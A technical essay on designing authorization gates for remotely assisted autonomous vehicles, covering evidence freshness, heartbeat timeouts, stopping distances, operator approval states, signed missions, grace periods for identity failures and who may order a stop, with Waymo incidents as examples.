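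Setting F equal to D is a policy choice, as Nikou and colleagues say. Its weakness is that it allows older evidence for a slower vehicle, even though an attacker can alter a file just as quickly however slowly the vehicle is moving. A vehicle 150 metres away at 50 km/h has a budget of 10.8 seconds, so the gate would accept a software check made 10 seconds before the request. The delivery van at the barrier has a speed of zero, so d ÷ v has no finite value and evidence of any age would pass.

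A gate for such a vehicle also needs a fixed limit on the age of evidence, based on how quickly what the evidence describes can change. A gap in oncoming traffic can close within seconds, while a van's identification number stays the same for years. Designers could then apply the fixed limit or the time budget, whichever is smaller.

### Why a tight freshness bound hides late decisions

A freshness bound that never exceeds the time budget has a side effect on the gate's records. Under periodic checks, the roadside unit already holds the evidence when the request arrives. By the time of the decision, that evidence is at least as old as the decision latency. If the decision misses the deadline and F is no larger than D, then:

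t_d − tₐ ≥ t_d − tᵣ > D ≥ F

Every late decision therefore also rests on stale evidence. When both margins are negative, the rules of Nikou and colleagues label the denial "stale", so the label "late" never appears.

Suppose a vehicle sends a request from 20 metres away at 110 km/h, which leaves a budget of 0.65 seconds. The roadside unit finishes a software check at that moment, but network congestion makes the decision take 0.8 seconds. The event is logged as "stale". An engineer relying on that entry might run the checks more often, which would not help because the network caused the delay.

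A fixed bound only partly solves this. With F at 3 seconds, the gate would label the late decision in this example as late. At 100 metres and the same speed, the budget is 3.3 seconds and the gate would no longer assign that label. Nikou and colleagues point out that obtaining new evidence after each request avoids the problem, since the evidence can then be younger than the request. Recording both margins with every denial would also reveal the slow decision, whichever label the gate assigned.

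None of the 50 trials in the experiment produced a late decision. The slowest took 624 milliseconds, only slightly less than 655, the smallest budget among the 60 combinations. Nikou and colleagues ran seven more trials while flooding the network with about 17,000 messages per second. The mean rose from 423 to 539 milliseconds, and the slowest trial took 656, just over the smallest budget. Seven trials are enough to show that flooding slows the decision but too few to estimate by how much. An attacker who cannot forge evidence might still cause refusals this way, although Nikou and colleagues did not attempt such an attack.

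### The shared host and other limits

The verifier and the decision logic both ran on the roadside unit whose software was being checked. An attacker in full control of that unit could suppress a failed check before the decision logic received it. The experiment therefore shows that the system detects a modified file while the decision logic is uncompromised, but not that a compromised gate would be unable to issue an approval. To establish the latter, Nikou and colleagues suggest moving the verifier to a separate machine or having the signal controller obtain its own verification result before it acts. A vehicle gate that verifies its own software has the same flaw.

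The distances in the table are also too short for real use, because dividing distance by speed gives the decision all the available time and leaves none for sending the command, changing the lights and clearing the junction. Evidence age was calculated rather than measured because the verifier's timestamps had a resolution of one second. The simulated vehicle kept a constant speed, only one vehicle sent a request at a time, and the messages went over an ordinary network instead of a vehicle radio. Another operator can reuse the formula but would have to measure Q on its own equipment.

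### Choosing a heartbeat timeout

A short heartbeat timeout closes the gate on harmless delays, while a long one lets the vehicle keep moving after it has lost its permission.

Wang and colleagues measured how quickly false alarms fall as the timeout grows. They recorded heartbeats for 24 hours at a time between computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium, then replayed the recordings to ten detection algorithms. Three more algorithms ran live because they send their own probes or share information between computers. The table gives the lowest false-alarm rate among the ten replayed algorithms within each detection time, with ten heartbeats per second and no real crashes. They count false alarms per unit of running time without naming the unit, and the last column assumes seconds.

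| Longest detection time | Lowest false-alarm rate | If the unit is seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 7.27 | 7 every second |
| 200 ms | 0.047 | 1 every 21 seconds |
| 500 ms | 0.0058 | 1 every 3 minutes |
| 2 s | 0.00021 | 1 every 79 minutes |

Sending heartbeats more often helped only when detection had to be very fast. At 100 heartbeats per second, the rate for detection within 100 milliseconds fell from 7.27 to 0.072, but the rate for detection within 500 milliseconds was slightly worse than at ten per second. One recording also contained a 220-second gap on a machine that had not crashed, which is longer than any timeout suitable for a vehicle.

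These computers stayed in one place. A moving vehicle is harder to keep connected because its connection passes from one mast to the next. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, drove a test vehicle around Minneapolis. Commands to the vehicle had a median delay of 17 milliseconds, and 64% arrived within the 20 milliseconds that an industry group specifies for remote driving. Video from the vehicle was delayed much more. Some handovers between masts delayed frames by hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, and these periods of high delay occasionally lasted tens of seconds. Heartbeats are much smaller than video, so they should be delayed less, but a designer needs to measure their delay on the actual route and in both directions.

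A heartbeat timer can detect changes in delay but not a constant delay. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a median total delay of 516 milliseconds on 4G and 498 on 5G for a parked vehicle under remote control. Heartbeats could arrive at even intervals over such a link while every message was already old. The gate therefore has to check the age of the evidence as well as the regularity of the heartbeat.

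Sending each message over two paths can reduce false alarms without a longer timeout. The remote-controlled robot in *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023) paused its arms whenever commands were delayed by more than 100 milliseconds. The arms paused seven times on the qualification day of a competition, when the team had turned off most traffic on one of its two radio bands. After the team began sending arm commands redundantly, they paused twice the next day and once the day after.

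How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the vehicle does when the timer runs out. The tracked rescue robot in *Athena* (2026) cuts its own power after 300 milliseconds without a message from its remote stop switch, which is reasonable for a slow machine with nobody driving behind it. On a city street, sudden braking is dangerous. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) simulates a remotely driven car that brakes to a standstill as soon as it loses its connection. Using about 186,000 starting situations from recordings of real urban traffic, the study found high rates of rear-end collisions for any substantial immediate braking. The driver behind cannot see a lost connection the way they could see a red light or a child in the road. Brettin and colleagues present the simulation as proof that such crashes are plausible, not as an estimate of how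 often they would happen.

### How far the vehicle travels before it stops

The distance a vehicle covers after its last valid message has two parts. During a timeout of τ seconds it continues at speed v, and then it brakes at a constant deceleration a:

Total distance = v × τ + v² ÷ (2a)

A deceleration of 4 m/s² is firm braking. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) uses this level to define the start of the emergency phase for automatic braking systems. The figures below assume that the link fails right after a message arrives and that the brakes respond at once.

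| Speed | Timeout | Before detection | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.3 s | 4 m | 24 m | 28 m |
| 50 km/h | 1 s | 14 m | 24 m | 38 m |
| 50 km/h | 2 s | 28 m | 24 m | 52 m |
| 110 km/h | 0.3 s | 9 m | 117 m | 126 m |
| 110 km/h | 1 s | 31 m | 117 m | 147 m |
| 110 km/h | 2 s | 61 m | 117 m | 178 m |

With a timeout of 1 second, the vehicle needs 38 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 147 metres from 110 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the timeout accounts for a smaller share of the stopping distance at higher speeds. Cutting the timeout from 1 second to 0.3 shortens the stopping distance by about a quarter at 50 km/h but only a seventh at 110 km/h, and it causes many more false alarms.

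Lowering the speed may then work better than shortening the timeout. If the vehicle can count on only 60 metres of clear road, a 1-second timeout and braking at 4 m/s² limit it to about 66 km/h. At 110 km/h, no timeout would be short enough, because braking alone takes 117 metres. Autoware's specification similarly links command timing to speed by requiring an emergency stop when commands arrive too rarely "to control the current vehicle speed", but it gives no formula for the limit.

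A gate can also use more than one time limit. Some of the algorithms that Wang and colleagues tested output a level of suspicion that rises as a heartbeat becomes more overdue, and each application sets its own threshold. A vehicle gate could refuse to start new manoeuvres after 300 milliseconds without a heartbeat, because a false alarm would cause only a short wait, and order braking after one second. A brief network delay would then hold the van at the barrier for a moment but would not make a van in moving traffic brake in front of the car behind it.

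## When approval is missing, late or withdrawn

A healthy heartbeat shows only that the van at the roadworks can reach its operations centre. The van may still have no usable approval, and what it should do next depends on why. It should resend the request if the first one never reached an operator, but not if an operator approved the pass and then withdrew the approval.

### Seven ways to lack an approval

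In each case below, the gate refuses any command that relies on the missing or outdated approval.

| State of the approval | What has happened at the barrier | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Never given | The planner proposes the pass before anyone has decided on it | The van sends a request |
| Pending | An operator has the request open but hasn't answered | The van waits until a set deadline, then records a timeout |
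| Expired | The operator said yes, but the van let a cyclist through and the time ran out | The van sends a new request with new images |
| Withdrawn | The operator said yes, saw a motorcycle and cancelled | The gate deletes the approval and confirms the cancellation |
| Replaced | The operator approved 15 km/h, then lowered the limit to 8 km/h | The gate applies only the newer limit |
| For another action | The operator approved reversing away, but the planner proposes passing | The gate permits only the reversing |
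| Overtaken by events | The road crew moves the cones after the operator has answered | The gate voids the approval and the van sends a new request |

A pending request must never become an approval because time has passed. Under Zabolotnii's rules for AI agents, a human review is pending, approved, rejected, timed out or returned for change. If a required review misses its deadline, the agent must defer the action or stop. An operator who is willing to let the van pass at walking pace could return the request for change, and the planner would then have to submit a slower plan for the operator to decide on. The rules also limit how often an agent may retry a failed step. A similar limit on requests would prevent the van from sending them to one operator after another until someone approves.

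Withdrawal is harder because the operator may cancel just as the van starts to move. Bucci, Caballero and Karp describe this race between using an authority and revoking it as unavoidable in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They want the enforcing component to require the current state of the authority before it acts. The gate would therefore check for a cancellation immediately before the van crosses the centre line. The operator should assume the van may still go until the gate confirms that the cancellation has arrived.

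Sequence numbers keep a delayed decision from replacing a newer one. If the operator approves the pass in message 4 and refuses it in message 5, the gate must apply message 5 even if message 4 arrives last. If two operators can respond to requests from the same van, their messages need a shared number sequence, or one operator could overrule the other without knowing it.

If the crew clears the barrier and reopens the lane, the van no longer needs to drive on the wrong side of the road, but its approval to do so may still be valid. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for an action that valid credentials still authorize after its purpose has ended. To prevent this, the gate has to check that the barrier is still there.

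### A single yes, a renewed permission or a scope

The effect of a lost link depends on the form of the approval. An operator can approve once, keep renewing a short permission, or set limits in advance within which the van may act alone. The table uses invented time limits and the earlier figure of about seven seconds for the pass.

| | Single yes | Renewed permission | Scope granted in advance |
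|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Pass this barrier, starting within 10 seconds | Pass this barrier while the console renews a one-second permission | Pass any barrier on this street at up to 15 km/h until 15:00 |
| Link fails before the pass | The van may start until the 10 seconds run out | The van stays where it is | The van may start |
| Link fails during the pass | The van finishes | The permission lapses in the oncoming lane | The van finishes and may pass the next barrier |
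| Longest use of the permission after a cancellation that never arrives | About 17 seconds | 1 second | Until 15:00, plus any pass already under way |

The renewed permission gives the operator the tightest control, but it's also the one that can strand the van in front of oncoming traffic. The scope keeps the van moving through long gaps in coverage, but it also lets the van pass barriers the operator has never seen.

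Chepuri and Srivastava describe a hospital robot whose scope allows it to carry one package of medicine through the public corridor to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. Suppose the robot passes a notice giving a different destination, as in their Room 101 example, but this notice might be genuine. Under the field-by-field rules they propose, text read by a camera cannot change the destination, so the robot needs a new decision from an authorized person. If it has lost contact, it cannot get that decision and must not change its destination, even if the notice is true.

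The van can combine these forms. It could require a single approval for this barrier and a working link when it starts, so that the operator can still call it back. While the link lasts, the operator could also cancel during the pass, which would trigger whichever protective action the designers have chosen. If the link fails after the van has crossed the line, the van would finish the pass and then need a new approval for the next barrier. Bucci and colleagues argue more generally that a system should treat a person's present ability to redirect or revoke an action as a separate input, which they find missing from current authorization frameworks.

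### Remote parking under UN Regulation 79

In remote-controlled parking, the driver normally stands outside the car and renews permission by holding down a control while the car steers itself into a space. UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment, covers these systems, and the Australian Department of Infrastructure reproduces a version of its 03 series in a draft national rule. In that text, the car must stop immediately if the driver releases the control, the control goes out of range or the car loses its signal. Opening a door or the boot must also stop it. The driver cannot steer or set the speed through the remote control, so holding it down expresses only continuing consent.

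An immediate stop suits parking because the system works only up to about 10 km/h and within 6 metres of the driver. At the firm braking of 4 m/s² used earlier, a car needs about 1 metre to stop from 10 km/h. The delivery van could stop from 15 km/h in just over 2 metres, but it would then be in the oncoming lane.

The regulation has since changed. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, records an amendment that accepts the driver's continuous movement as an alternative to a held control. During the discussions, the British expert asked how drivers would know how to stop the car. This is a serious question because a driver can stop the car by letting go of a held control, but one who sees a child behind the car may run towards it, and running is also movement.

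A later correction requires systems that track the driver's position and movement to let the driver switch them off through a "simple and obvious action" that the system recognises, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026). The UN's vehicle forum has also adopted a 05 series of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) summarises as letting the driver slow or stop the manoeuvre sooner than the system intended. The common summary of the rule, that the car stops when the driver lets go, is therefore true only of systems with a control the driver must hold.

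### Movement authority on European railways

In the radio-based form of the European Train Control System (ETCS), a control centre grants each train a scope by sending it a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point on the track. An onboard computer calculates the braking needed to stop there and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't.

The computer also monitors the time since the last valid message from the centre. When that time exceeds a limit set by the railway, the train makes an emergency stop, applies ordinary braking or does not react, depending on how the railway has configured it. If it does not react, the train can still use the permission it already holds, but it cannot obtain more or run past the end of its authority, so this setting is not fail-open.

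In ETCS, the centre can also withdraw permission by sending a train a request to shorten its authority. The on-board computer accepts the request only if the train can still stop by the new end point with normal braking. Otherwise, the old authority stands. For real danger, the centre can send a separate emergency message that stops the train at once. A gate for the van could use the same distinction, with one message for "don't start if you haven't already" and another for "stop now".

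The comparison with a road vehicle is limited because signalling equipment reserves a stretch of track for one train, whereas nobody reserves the oncoming lane for the van. The main basis for the train's authority therefore still holds while the radio is silent. An operator's approval can reasonably cover lasting conditions, such as which streets the van may use, but the van must check for itself that the lane is empty each time it crosses the line.

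### What an approval must specify

The gate can check an approval against the van and its command only if the approval contains the details to compare. It should state the van's identification number, the permitted manoeuvre, the mission version (the number of the plan that the operator saw), the positions of the barrier and cones in the images, and the latest start and finish times.

An approval must also stay tied to the action it covers. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed the permission and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to valid permissions, and the remedy was a single signature over both.

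Zabolotnii binds an approval to the versions of the context, rules, software component, input and output recorded in the evidence the reviewer saw. If any of them changes before the agent acts, the approval is void. The gate also repeats all its checks just before the agent acts, even if nothing has changed. Taken literally, voiding the approval after any change would never let the van move, because its cameras supply new input many times a second and its planner keeps adjusting the path. Designers therefore have to set tolerances. For example, the approval might cover any path within a marked strip of the oncoming lane, provided the barrier is within half a metre of where the operator saw it. Wider tolerances cause fewer false refusals but allow more actions that the operator never considered.

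The evidence for version checks is limited so far. Zabolotnii tested the full set of rules on 24 invented episodes containing 72 attempted actions, and the resulting decisions matched the labels that two AI judges assigned. A separately written program that also tracked state matched the same labels. This suggests that a gate benefits from keeping a record of what a reviewer approved, but not that it needs this particular set of rules.

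UN Regulation 79 shows how precise the time and state conditions can be. Some cars change lanes by themselves on motorways after the driver switches on the indicator. Under the 03 series text, a car that starts the manoeuvre automatically must do so 3 to 5 seconds after the driver switches on the indicator. If the driver has to confirm with a second action, the car must start within 7 seconds of the indicator and within 3 seconds of the confirmation. A car or light van must then complete the manoeuvre in less than 5 seconds.

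Before the manoeuvre starts, the system cancels the request if it no longer detects the lane markings, if the driver isn't holding the wheel or if a vehicle is approaching too fast from behind. The regulation calculates the smallest acceptable gap to that vehicle as:

S = (v_r − v) × 0.4 + (v_r − v)² ÷ (2 × 3) + v × 1

Here v is the speed of the car changing lanes and v_r the speed of the vehicle behind, both in metres per second. The formula allows the vehicle behind 0.4 seconds before it brakes at 3 m/s², and leaves a gap equal to the distance the car changing lanes travels in one second. If that car is travelling at 90 km/h and another is approaching from behind at 126 km/h, the required distance is about 46 metres. The vehicles must be at least that far apart when the manoeuvre starts, regardless of how far apart they were when the driver used the indicator.

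### A yes that arrives 20 seconds late

Suppose the van sends request 41 at second 0, asking to carry out plan 7, a 30-metre pass at 15 km/h. At second 5 the operator sees that the oncoming lane is clear for 250 metres beyond the roadworks and approves the plan, provided the van starts by second 15. Network congestion delays the approval, which arrives at second 25.

At second 12, the road crew extends the line of cones by 12 metres. The planner replaces plan 7 with plan 8, a 42-metre pass that takes about 10 seconds instead of 7. A car that was just out of the operator's view at second 5 has been approaching at 50 km/h. By second 25 it has covered 278 metres and is almost level with the van.

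| Check at second 25 | Result |
|---|---|
| The signature is valid and the operator is entitled to approve | Pass |
| The approval names this van and request 41 | Pass |
| The time to start has not run out | Fail |
| The approved plan is the current plan | Fail |
| The cones are where the operator saw them | Fail |

The gate refuses, and the van's own safety check should also detect the approaching car. The failed checks overlap here, but each can matter on its own. If the time limit had been 60 seconds, the approval would have been in time, and only the other two checks would have exposed the change. If the van's sensors had missed the moved cones, the planner would have kept plan 7, and only the time limit would have stopped the van.

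The gate has to count the 20 seconds the approval spent in the network. The van can do this without relying on the operator's clock by timing its own request. An answer to request 41 cannot be older than the request, so the gate can refuse any answer that arrives more than a set time after it sent the request.

The gate should then discard the approval. If it kept the message until the oncoming car had passed, the lane would look clear and the van would set off on an approval given for a different set of cones. Instead, the van sends request 42 with new images, and the operator's screen should show that request 41 has lapsed. If answers keep arriving 20 seconds late, sending more requests won't help until someone fixes the delay, which may come from the network or an overloaded operations centre.

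### A genuine approval that is wrong

An approval can meet all of these conditions and still be a mistake. A critic could fairly object that the gate then makes matters worse by making a bad decision look as if it had been checked. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that a signature does not prove that a mission is safe or correctly written. The case of the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 shows how much a gate could do about a mistaken approval.

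According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, on a clear morning, and three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. A fourth passed after the Waymo sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals and before the agent wrongly answered "No". When the Waymo drove on, the car behind it followed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

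Like the identity checks, a check on the age of the answer would probably have found nothing wrong. Requiring approval for the pass itself might have done more, because the agent would have had to answer a question such as "May I pass this stopped bus?", which makes the consequence plain. The original question also combined two facts, so "no" could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Software cannot compare such an answer with what the sensors detect unless the answer specifies which was meant. Better wording would still not have helped an agent who misread the image.

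The gate could also have checked the answer against what the car's software had detected. The NTSB's account does not describe those detections, so it is unclear how well this would have worked. The car presumably sent the question because its software's detection was uncertain, and an uncertain detection is weak grounds for overruling a person.

A one-sided rule would handle that uncertainty better. Any agent could keep the car waiting, but once the car had detected a possible school bus, releasing it would take a "No" from one agent plus either a clear view of folded stop arms or a second agent's agreement. The car would sometimes wait needlessly behind parked buses, but that is a small harm compared with the risk of hitting a child. A second agent looking at the same poor image might repeat the first one's mistake, so evidence from the car's own sensors is the better safeguard where it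 is available. If the sensors and both agents all missed the stop arms, the gate would have no evidence for holding the car and would let it go.

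## When identity cannot be established

The agent in Austin was genuine but wrong. The opposite problem arises when an approval is correct but the gate cannot confirm who sent it. An operator might look at the roadworks, judge the oncoming lane correctly and send "proceed" with a certificate that expired at midnight. The gate must refuse, because someone who had stolen the certificate could have sent the same message.

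### Issuer, vehicle and software

The gate relies on three identities: the issuer of the command or approval, the vehicle it is for, and the software that makes the decision.

| Identity | Usual evidence | What a loss looks like for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A signature, plus a certificate linking the signing key to a person or service | The certificate has expired, or someone has stolen the operator's key |
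| Vehicle | An identifier in the signed message, which the gate compares with the van's own | A mechanic fits a computer from another van, and that van's approvals now pass the check |
| Deciding software | A fingerprint of the installed software, which a verifier compares with the approved version | An update stops halfway, or an attacker installs a gate that accepts everything |

An intact gate can still reject a command when the issuer is in doubt, but if an attacker has replaced the gate, another component has to reject the command. For example, the steering and brake electronics could accept only commands that carry a code computed with a secret key, and a security chip could release that key only to approved software. A modified gate would then be unable to move or stop the van, so the van would need a separate controller to bring it to a halt.

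### What the operator signs

AuthGuard-R, the gate that Chepuri and Srivastava designed for robots, checks the first two identities and assumes the third. It starts from a structured mission, M, which software builds by turning the operator's request into a set of fields. A language model may suggest the fields, but they have no force until the operator confirms them, which happens before signing.

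The fields include the mission's number, the robot's identifier, the issuer, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits such as speed, and conditions on the robot's state. There is also an expiry time, a nonce that makes the mission unique and a rule for how many people must approve. The operator's signature σ is:

σ = Sign(H(tag ‖ Encode(M)))

Encode always turns the same mission into the same string of bytes. The tag is a fixed label that prevents anyone from passing off a signature made for another purpose as a signed mission. H computes a short fingerprint of the tag and the encoded mission joined together, and Sign uses the operator's secret key. The mission token consists of the mission, the signature and the operator's certificate.

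### The checks, in order

When the planner proposes an action, the gate works through these questions:

1. Is the certificate valid?
2. Does the signature match the mission?
3. Are the fields well formed, and is the expiry time still in the future?
4. Does the registry, a stored record of every mission's status, show this one as active and not revoked?
5. Does the robot identifier match this robot?
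6. Does the mission permit this action in the present state and at the present time?
7. Has the required number of people approved it?

The gate refuses the command if any of the first six steps fails. If the seventh fails, it requests the missing approval. If every step passes, the gate updates the registry, writes an audit record and accepts the command, but the separate safety check must also pass before the robot moves.

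The number of approvers required depends on the risk. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest one for ordinary travel in a public corridor, two for a restricted area, and a larger fixed number for tasks such as handling hazardous material. The planner cannot lower the requirement by describing an action in milder words, because the gate first converts every proposal into a standard form.

Stopping at the first failed check can hide other failures, much as the label "stale" hid late decisions. If a thief copies a token from one van and tries it on another after it has expired, the log shows only an expired mission, so nobody looks for a theft. If the gate ran the remaining checks after refusing, the log would also show that the token was issued for a different van.

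Checking a signature for each of the roughly 240 commands in the van's pass would also be wasteful. Chepuri and Srivastava propose verifying the token once and keeping the verified mission in protected memory. Later commands need checks only on freshness, state, scope, the source of each value and whether the robot has already used a one-time step. These checks don't include the operator's certificate, so if the company cancels it during the pass, the stored mission will stay in force unless someone also revokes the mission itself.

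### What cryptography guarantees

Chepuri and Srivastava prove an upper limit on an attacker's chance of getting an unauthorized action past the gate:

chance of a bypass ≤ chance of forging a signature + chance of finding a hash collision

A hash collision occurs when two different missions have the same fingerprint. With sound algorithms, both chances are negligible. But the proof holds only if the attacker doesn't have the operator's key and the software that decides which actions a mission permits has no errors. A sensible attacker would therefore try to steal the key or exploit an error in that software rather than attack the algorithms.

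| Protection | What the signature secures | What else must be true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission ends on time | The expiry time | The clock is right | An expired mission still runs |
| Nobody can use it twice | The nonce and mission number | The registry remembers used missions | An old mission runs again |
| It works on one van only | The van's identifier | The van's own record of its identity is right | Another van's mission runs |
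| It applies at one barrier | The permitted region | The position estimate is right | The van crosses the line in the wrong street |

Protection against replay, the reuse of a genuine message, depends heavily on assumptions. If an attacker records Monday's approval for the van and sends it again on Tuesday, the signature is still valid, and the nonce helps only if the van has kept a record of it. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that the chance of a successful replay is exactly zero, not just negligible, but their proof assumes a registry that never loses an entry, which is close to assuming the result.

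A vehicle needs a trustworthy local identity to prevent a token meant for another vehicle from being used on it. A name supplied over the network is not enough because an attacker can change it in transit, so Chepuri and Srivastava suggest tying the identifier to a device certificate or a security chip. They also want the token to specify the robot's class or capabilities if its software can move between machines. The same software might run a small van and a heavy truck, and a strip of oncoming lane wide enough for the van could be too narrow for the truck.

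### Refusing at once or allowing a grace period

Identity evidence often fails for ordinary reasons, such as a server outage or a flat battery, and the gate may hold a cached identity that was valid a few minutes earlier. AuthGuard-R fails closed in such cases. Bucci and colleagues observe that most systems instead continue when they cannot complete a check. They regard denial as the right default but accept exceptions where denial has worse consequences than continuing, provided that someone has designed and justified each one. A grace period is such an exception, so its designers need to state how long it lasts and what exposure it creates.

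| Loss | Cost of refusing at once | What a grace period allows | Exposure it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation service unreachable | The van starts no new manoeuvres that need approval | Keys that were good at the last check | A stolen key works for up to the whole grace period after its cancellation |
| Clock wrong after a restart | The van stays in the depot | Driving on the last saved time | Every expiry comes late by the time the van was off |
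| Registry restored from an old copy | Operators must reissue every open mission | Missions that the old copy lists as active | Used and cancelled missions work again until they expire |
| Certificate expires mid-journey | The van may stop in the oncoming lane | Finishing the manoeuvre under way | An expired key counts for a few more seconds |

**The revocation service is unreachable.** Suppose a thief copies an operator's key at 09:40, the van last checks the list of cancelled keys at 10:00, and the company cancels the key at 10:05. The van then loses contact with the service. With a grace period of 30 minutes, its gate accepts the thief's signature until 10:30, 25 minutes after the cancellation. An attacker who can block the connection would do so right after a successful check, to use the stolen key for as long as possible. The grace period has to run from the last successful check, because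 an attacker could extend it if it started when the gate noticed the outage or restarted after a reboot.

A van under remote assistance can often confirm that the operator's key is still good without connecting to the revocation service. The van needs a working link to receive an approval, so the operations centre can use that link to send a recent signed statement confirming this. Where that isn't possible, the van can accept older evidence for a grace period that depends on the manoeuvre. Ten minutes might be tolerable for continuing along an approved route, but crossing into oncoming traffic should need current evidence.

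**The clock is wrong after a restart.** A wrong clock may pass every check, whereas a missing one causes a refusal. Suppose the van shuts down at 20:00 and starts again at 05:00 with its clock still showing 20:00. Until 08:00, it will accept a mission that expired at 23:00. Saving the time regularly at least prevents the clock from starting years in the past.

To recover, the van can request a signed time from a server, with a nonce to prove that the reply is new. If the reply takes 0.2 seconds, the time it gives is at most 0.2 seconds out of date. The van should verify the reply with a stored key, because it cannot judge whether the server's certificate has expired until it knows the time. Waiting for the reply causes little disruption in a depot. If the computer restarts on the road, it can get the time from another computer in the van that kept running, and a few seconds of error are acceptable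 if they let the van stay in lane.

**Restoring the registry from an old backup can reactivate a cancelled mission.** Suppose a mission lets the van pass any barrier on one street until 15:00. The registry is backed up at 02:00, the operator cancels the mission at 09:00, and at 11:00 a technician replaces a failed disk and restores the backup. The cancelled mission is then active for another four hours, and its signature, expiry time and vehicle identifier are all valid.

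Chepuri and Srivastava name stable storage, a trusted remote checkpoint and monotonic counters, which can only go up, as defences. The gate would raise a counter in a security chip at every registry update and save the new value in the registry, so a restored old copy would contain a lower number than the chip. The audit log can serve as a remote checkpoint. Each record includes a fingerprint of the one before, and the gate periodically stores the latest fingerprint with a separate service. The interval between these updates limits how much of the log can be lost unnoticed.

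A grace period makes little sense here, because the gate has lost the record it would use to decide which cached missions are still valid. Short-lived approvals limit the damage better. An approval that the van must use within ten seconds would have expired long before the technician arrived.

**A certificate expires mid-journey.** If the operator's certificate expires at 14:00:00 and the van starts its seven-second pass at 13:59:57, a gate that checks the certificate with every command will close three seconds into the pass, while the van is in the oncoming lane. Expiry is the only loss in the table whose timing is known in advance, so the gate can refuse to start any manoeuvre unless the certificate will outlast it with some margin. This removes the need for a grace period in most cases.

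Expiry also differs from cancellation, which may mean that someone has stolen the key. A certificate that expires on schedule is no evidence of theft, so finishing the pass with it carries little risk. Bucci and colleagues ask standards bodies to separate the lifetime of a credential from the lifetime of the mission. They are mainly concerned with credentials that stay valid after they are no longer needed, but the separation also helps when a credential expires during a manoeuvre.

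### Who may order a stop

A command to stop needs different treatment, because refusing it can be dangerous. If a stop requires a valid signature, a lost key, an expired certificate or a wrong clock can block it, but if it requires no proof, anyone with a suitable transmitter can halt the van.

The earlier comparison of harms shows roughly how much proof to demand. In the same invented units, a needless stop on a quiet street has a harm of 5 and a collision has a harm of 1,000. The gate should then refuse a stop only if the chance that it is false exceeds 1,000 ÷ (5 + 1,000), or about 99.5%. On a motorway, a needless stop could cause a collision. If the harm of a needless stop there is also 1,000, the threshold falls to 50%. This calculation treats each command separately, so it does not account for an attacker who sends false stops repeatedly.

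In AuthGuard-R, stopping is a protective action. A false warning on a sign carries no authority, but it can still cause the planner to propose a stop, which the gate may then allow. Chepuri and Srivastava's proofs do not cover denial of service.

Designers can vary both the proof that a stop requires and the effect it has:

| Source of the stop | Proof required | Effect on the van | What an abuser could do |
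|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the van's body | Being there to press it | Stays stopped until someone has checked around it | Hold up one van by standing next to it |
| Stop-only key | A signature from a key that cannot authorize movement | Makes a controlled stop | Halt the van after stealing the key, but not drive it |
| Unsigned radio message or shout | None | Slows down and alerts an operator | Delay the van repeatedly |

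The stop-only key resolves much of the conflict. The company can store it apart from the ordinary keys and give it to more people, since a thief could only use it to halt a vehicle. It can also remain valid for a long time, so a clock fault is less likely to disable it. Each van needs its own key, because a thief with a fleet-wide key could stop every van. An attacker could still record a genuine stop command and replay it. Sequence numbers prevent this while the registry works. If the registry fails, the gate can still accept the stop command and let the van slow down gently, which limits the harm from a replayed message.

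Who may release a stop matters almost as much. If a stranger can halt the van with a one-second message and only an operator can release it, the stranger can waste a lot of the company's time. A slow-down after an unsigned message could therefore end after half a minute if no authorized person has confirmed it and the van's sensors show a clear road. A stop triggered by the button, however, should hold until someone has looked, because the person who pressed it may have seen a child under the van, where no sensor reaches.

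Ignoring repeated stop commands is a poor defence against false ones, because the fourth in an hour may be real. It is safer to make each false stop less disruptive.

### A police officer's raised hand

The law requires drivers to obey a police officer who is directing traffic, even against a green light, but no cryptographic key can authenticate a hand signal. AuthGuard-R's rule that camera input cannot change the mission suits a hospital corridor with a misleading notice on the wall. On a public road, a gate that applied the rule strictly would treat an officer's hand signal as an untrusted image.

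Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, one over this kind of situation and one over closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-news site's retelling of Waymo's filing, gives the fullest description of the crash behind the recall. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The shorter Reuters report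 in The Straits Times also says that the car followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

Neither account explains how the software represented the officer's instruction, but the sequence fits a common mistake in wording a rule. "Wait while the officer signals stop" and "wait until the officer signals go" give the same result as long as the officer is in view. If a truck blocks the car's view of the officer, the first rule releases the car, while the second holds it. A fail-closed gate needs the second rule because the officer's instruction still applies when the car can't see the officer.

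The second rule also needs an exit condition, or the car could wait indefinitely for an officer who has left. After a set time without a view of the officer, the car can send a remote operator a request to confirm whether anyone is still directing traffic, but it should not depart just because that time has passed.

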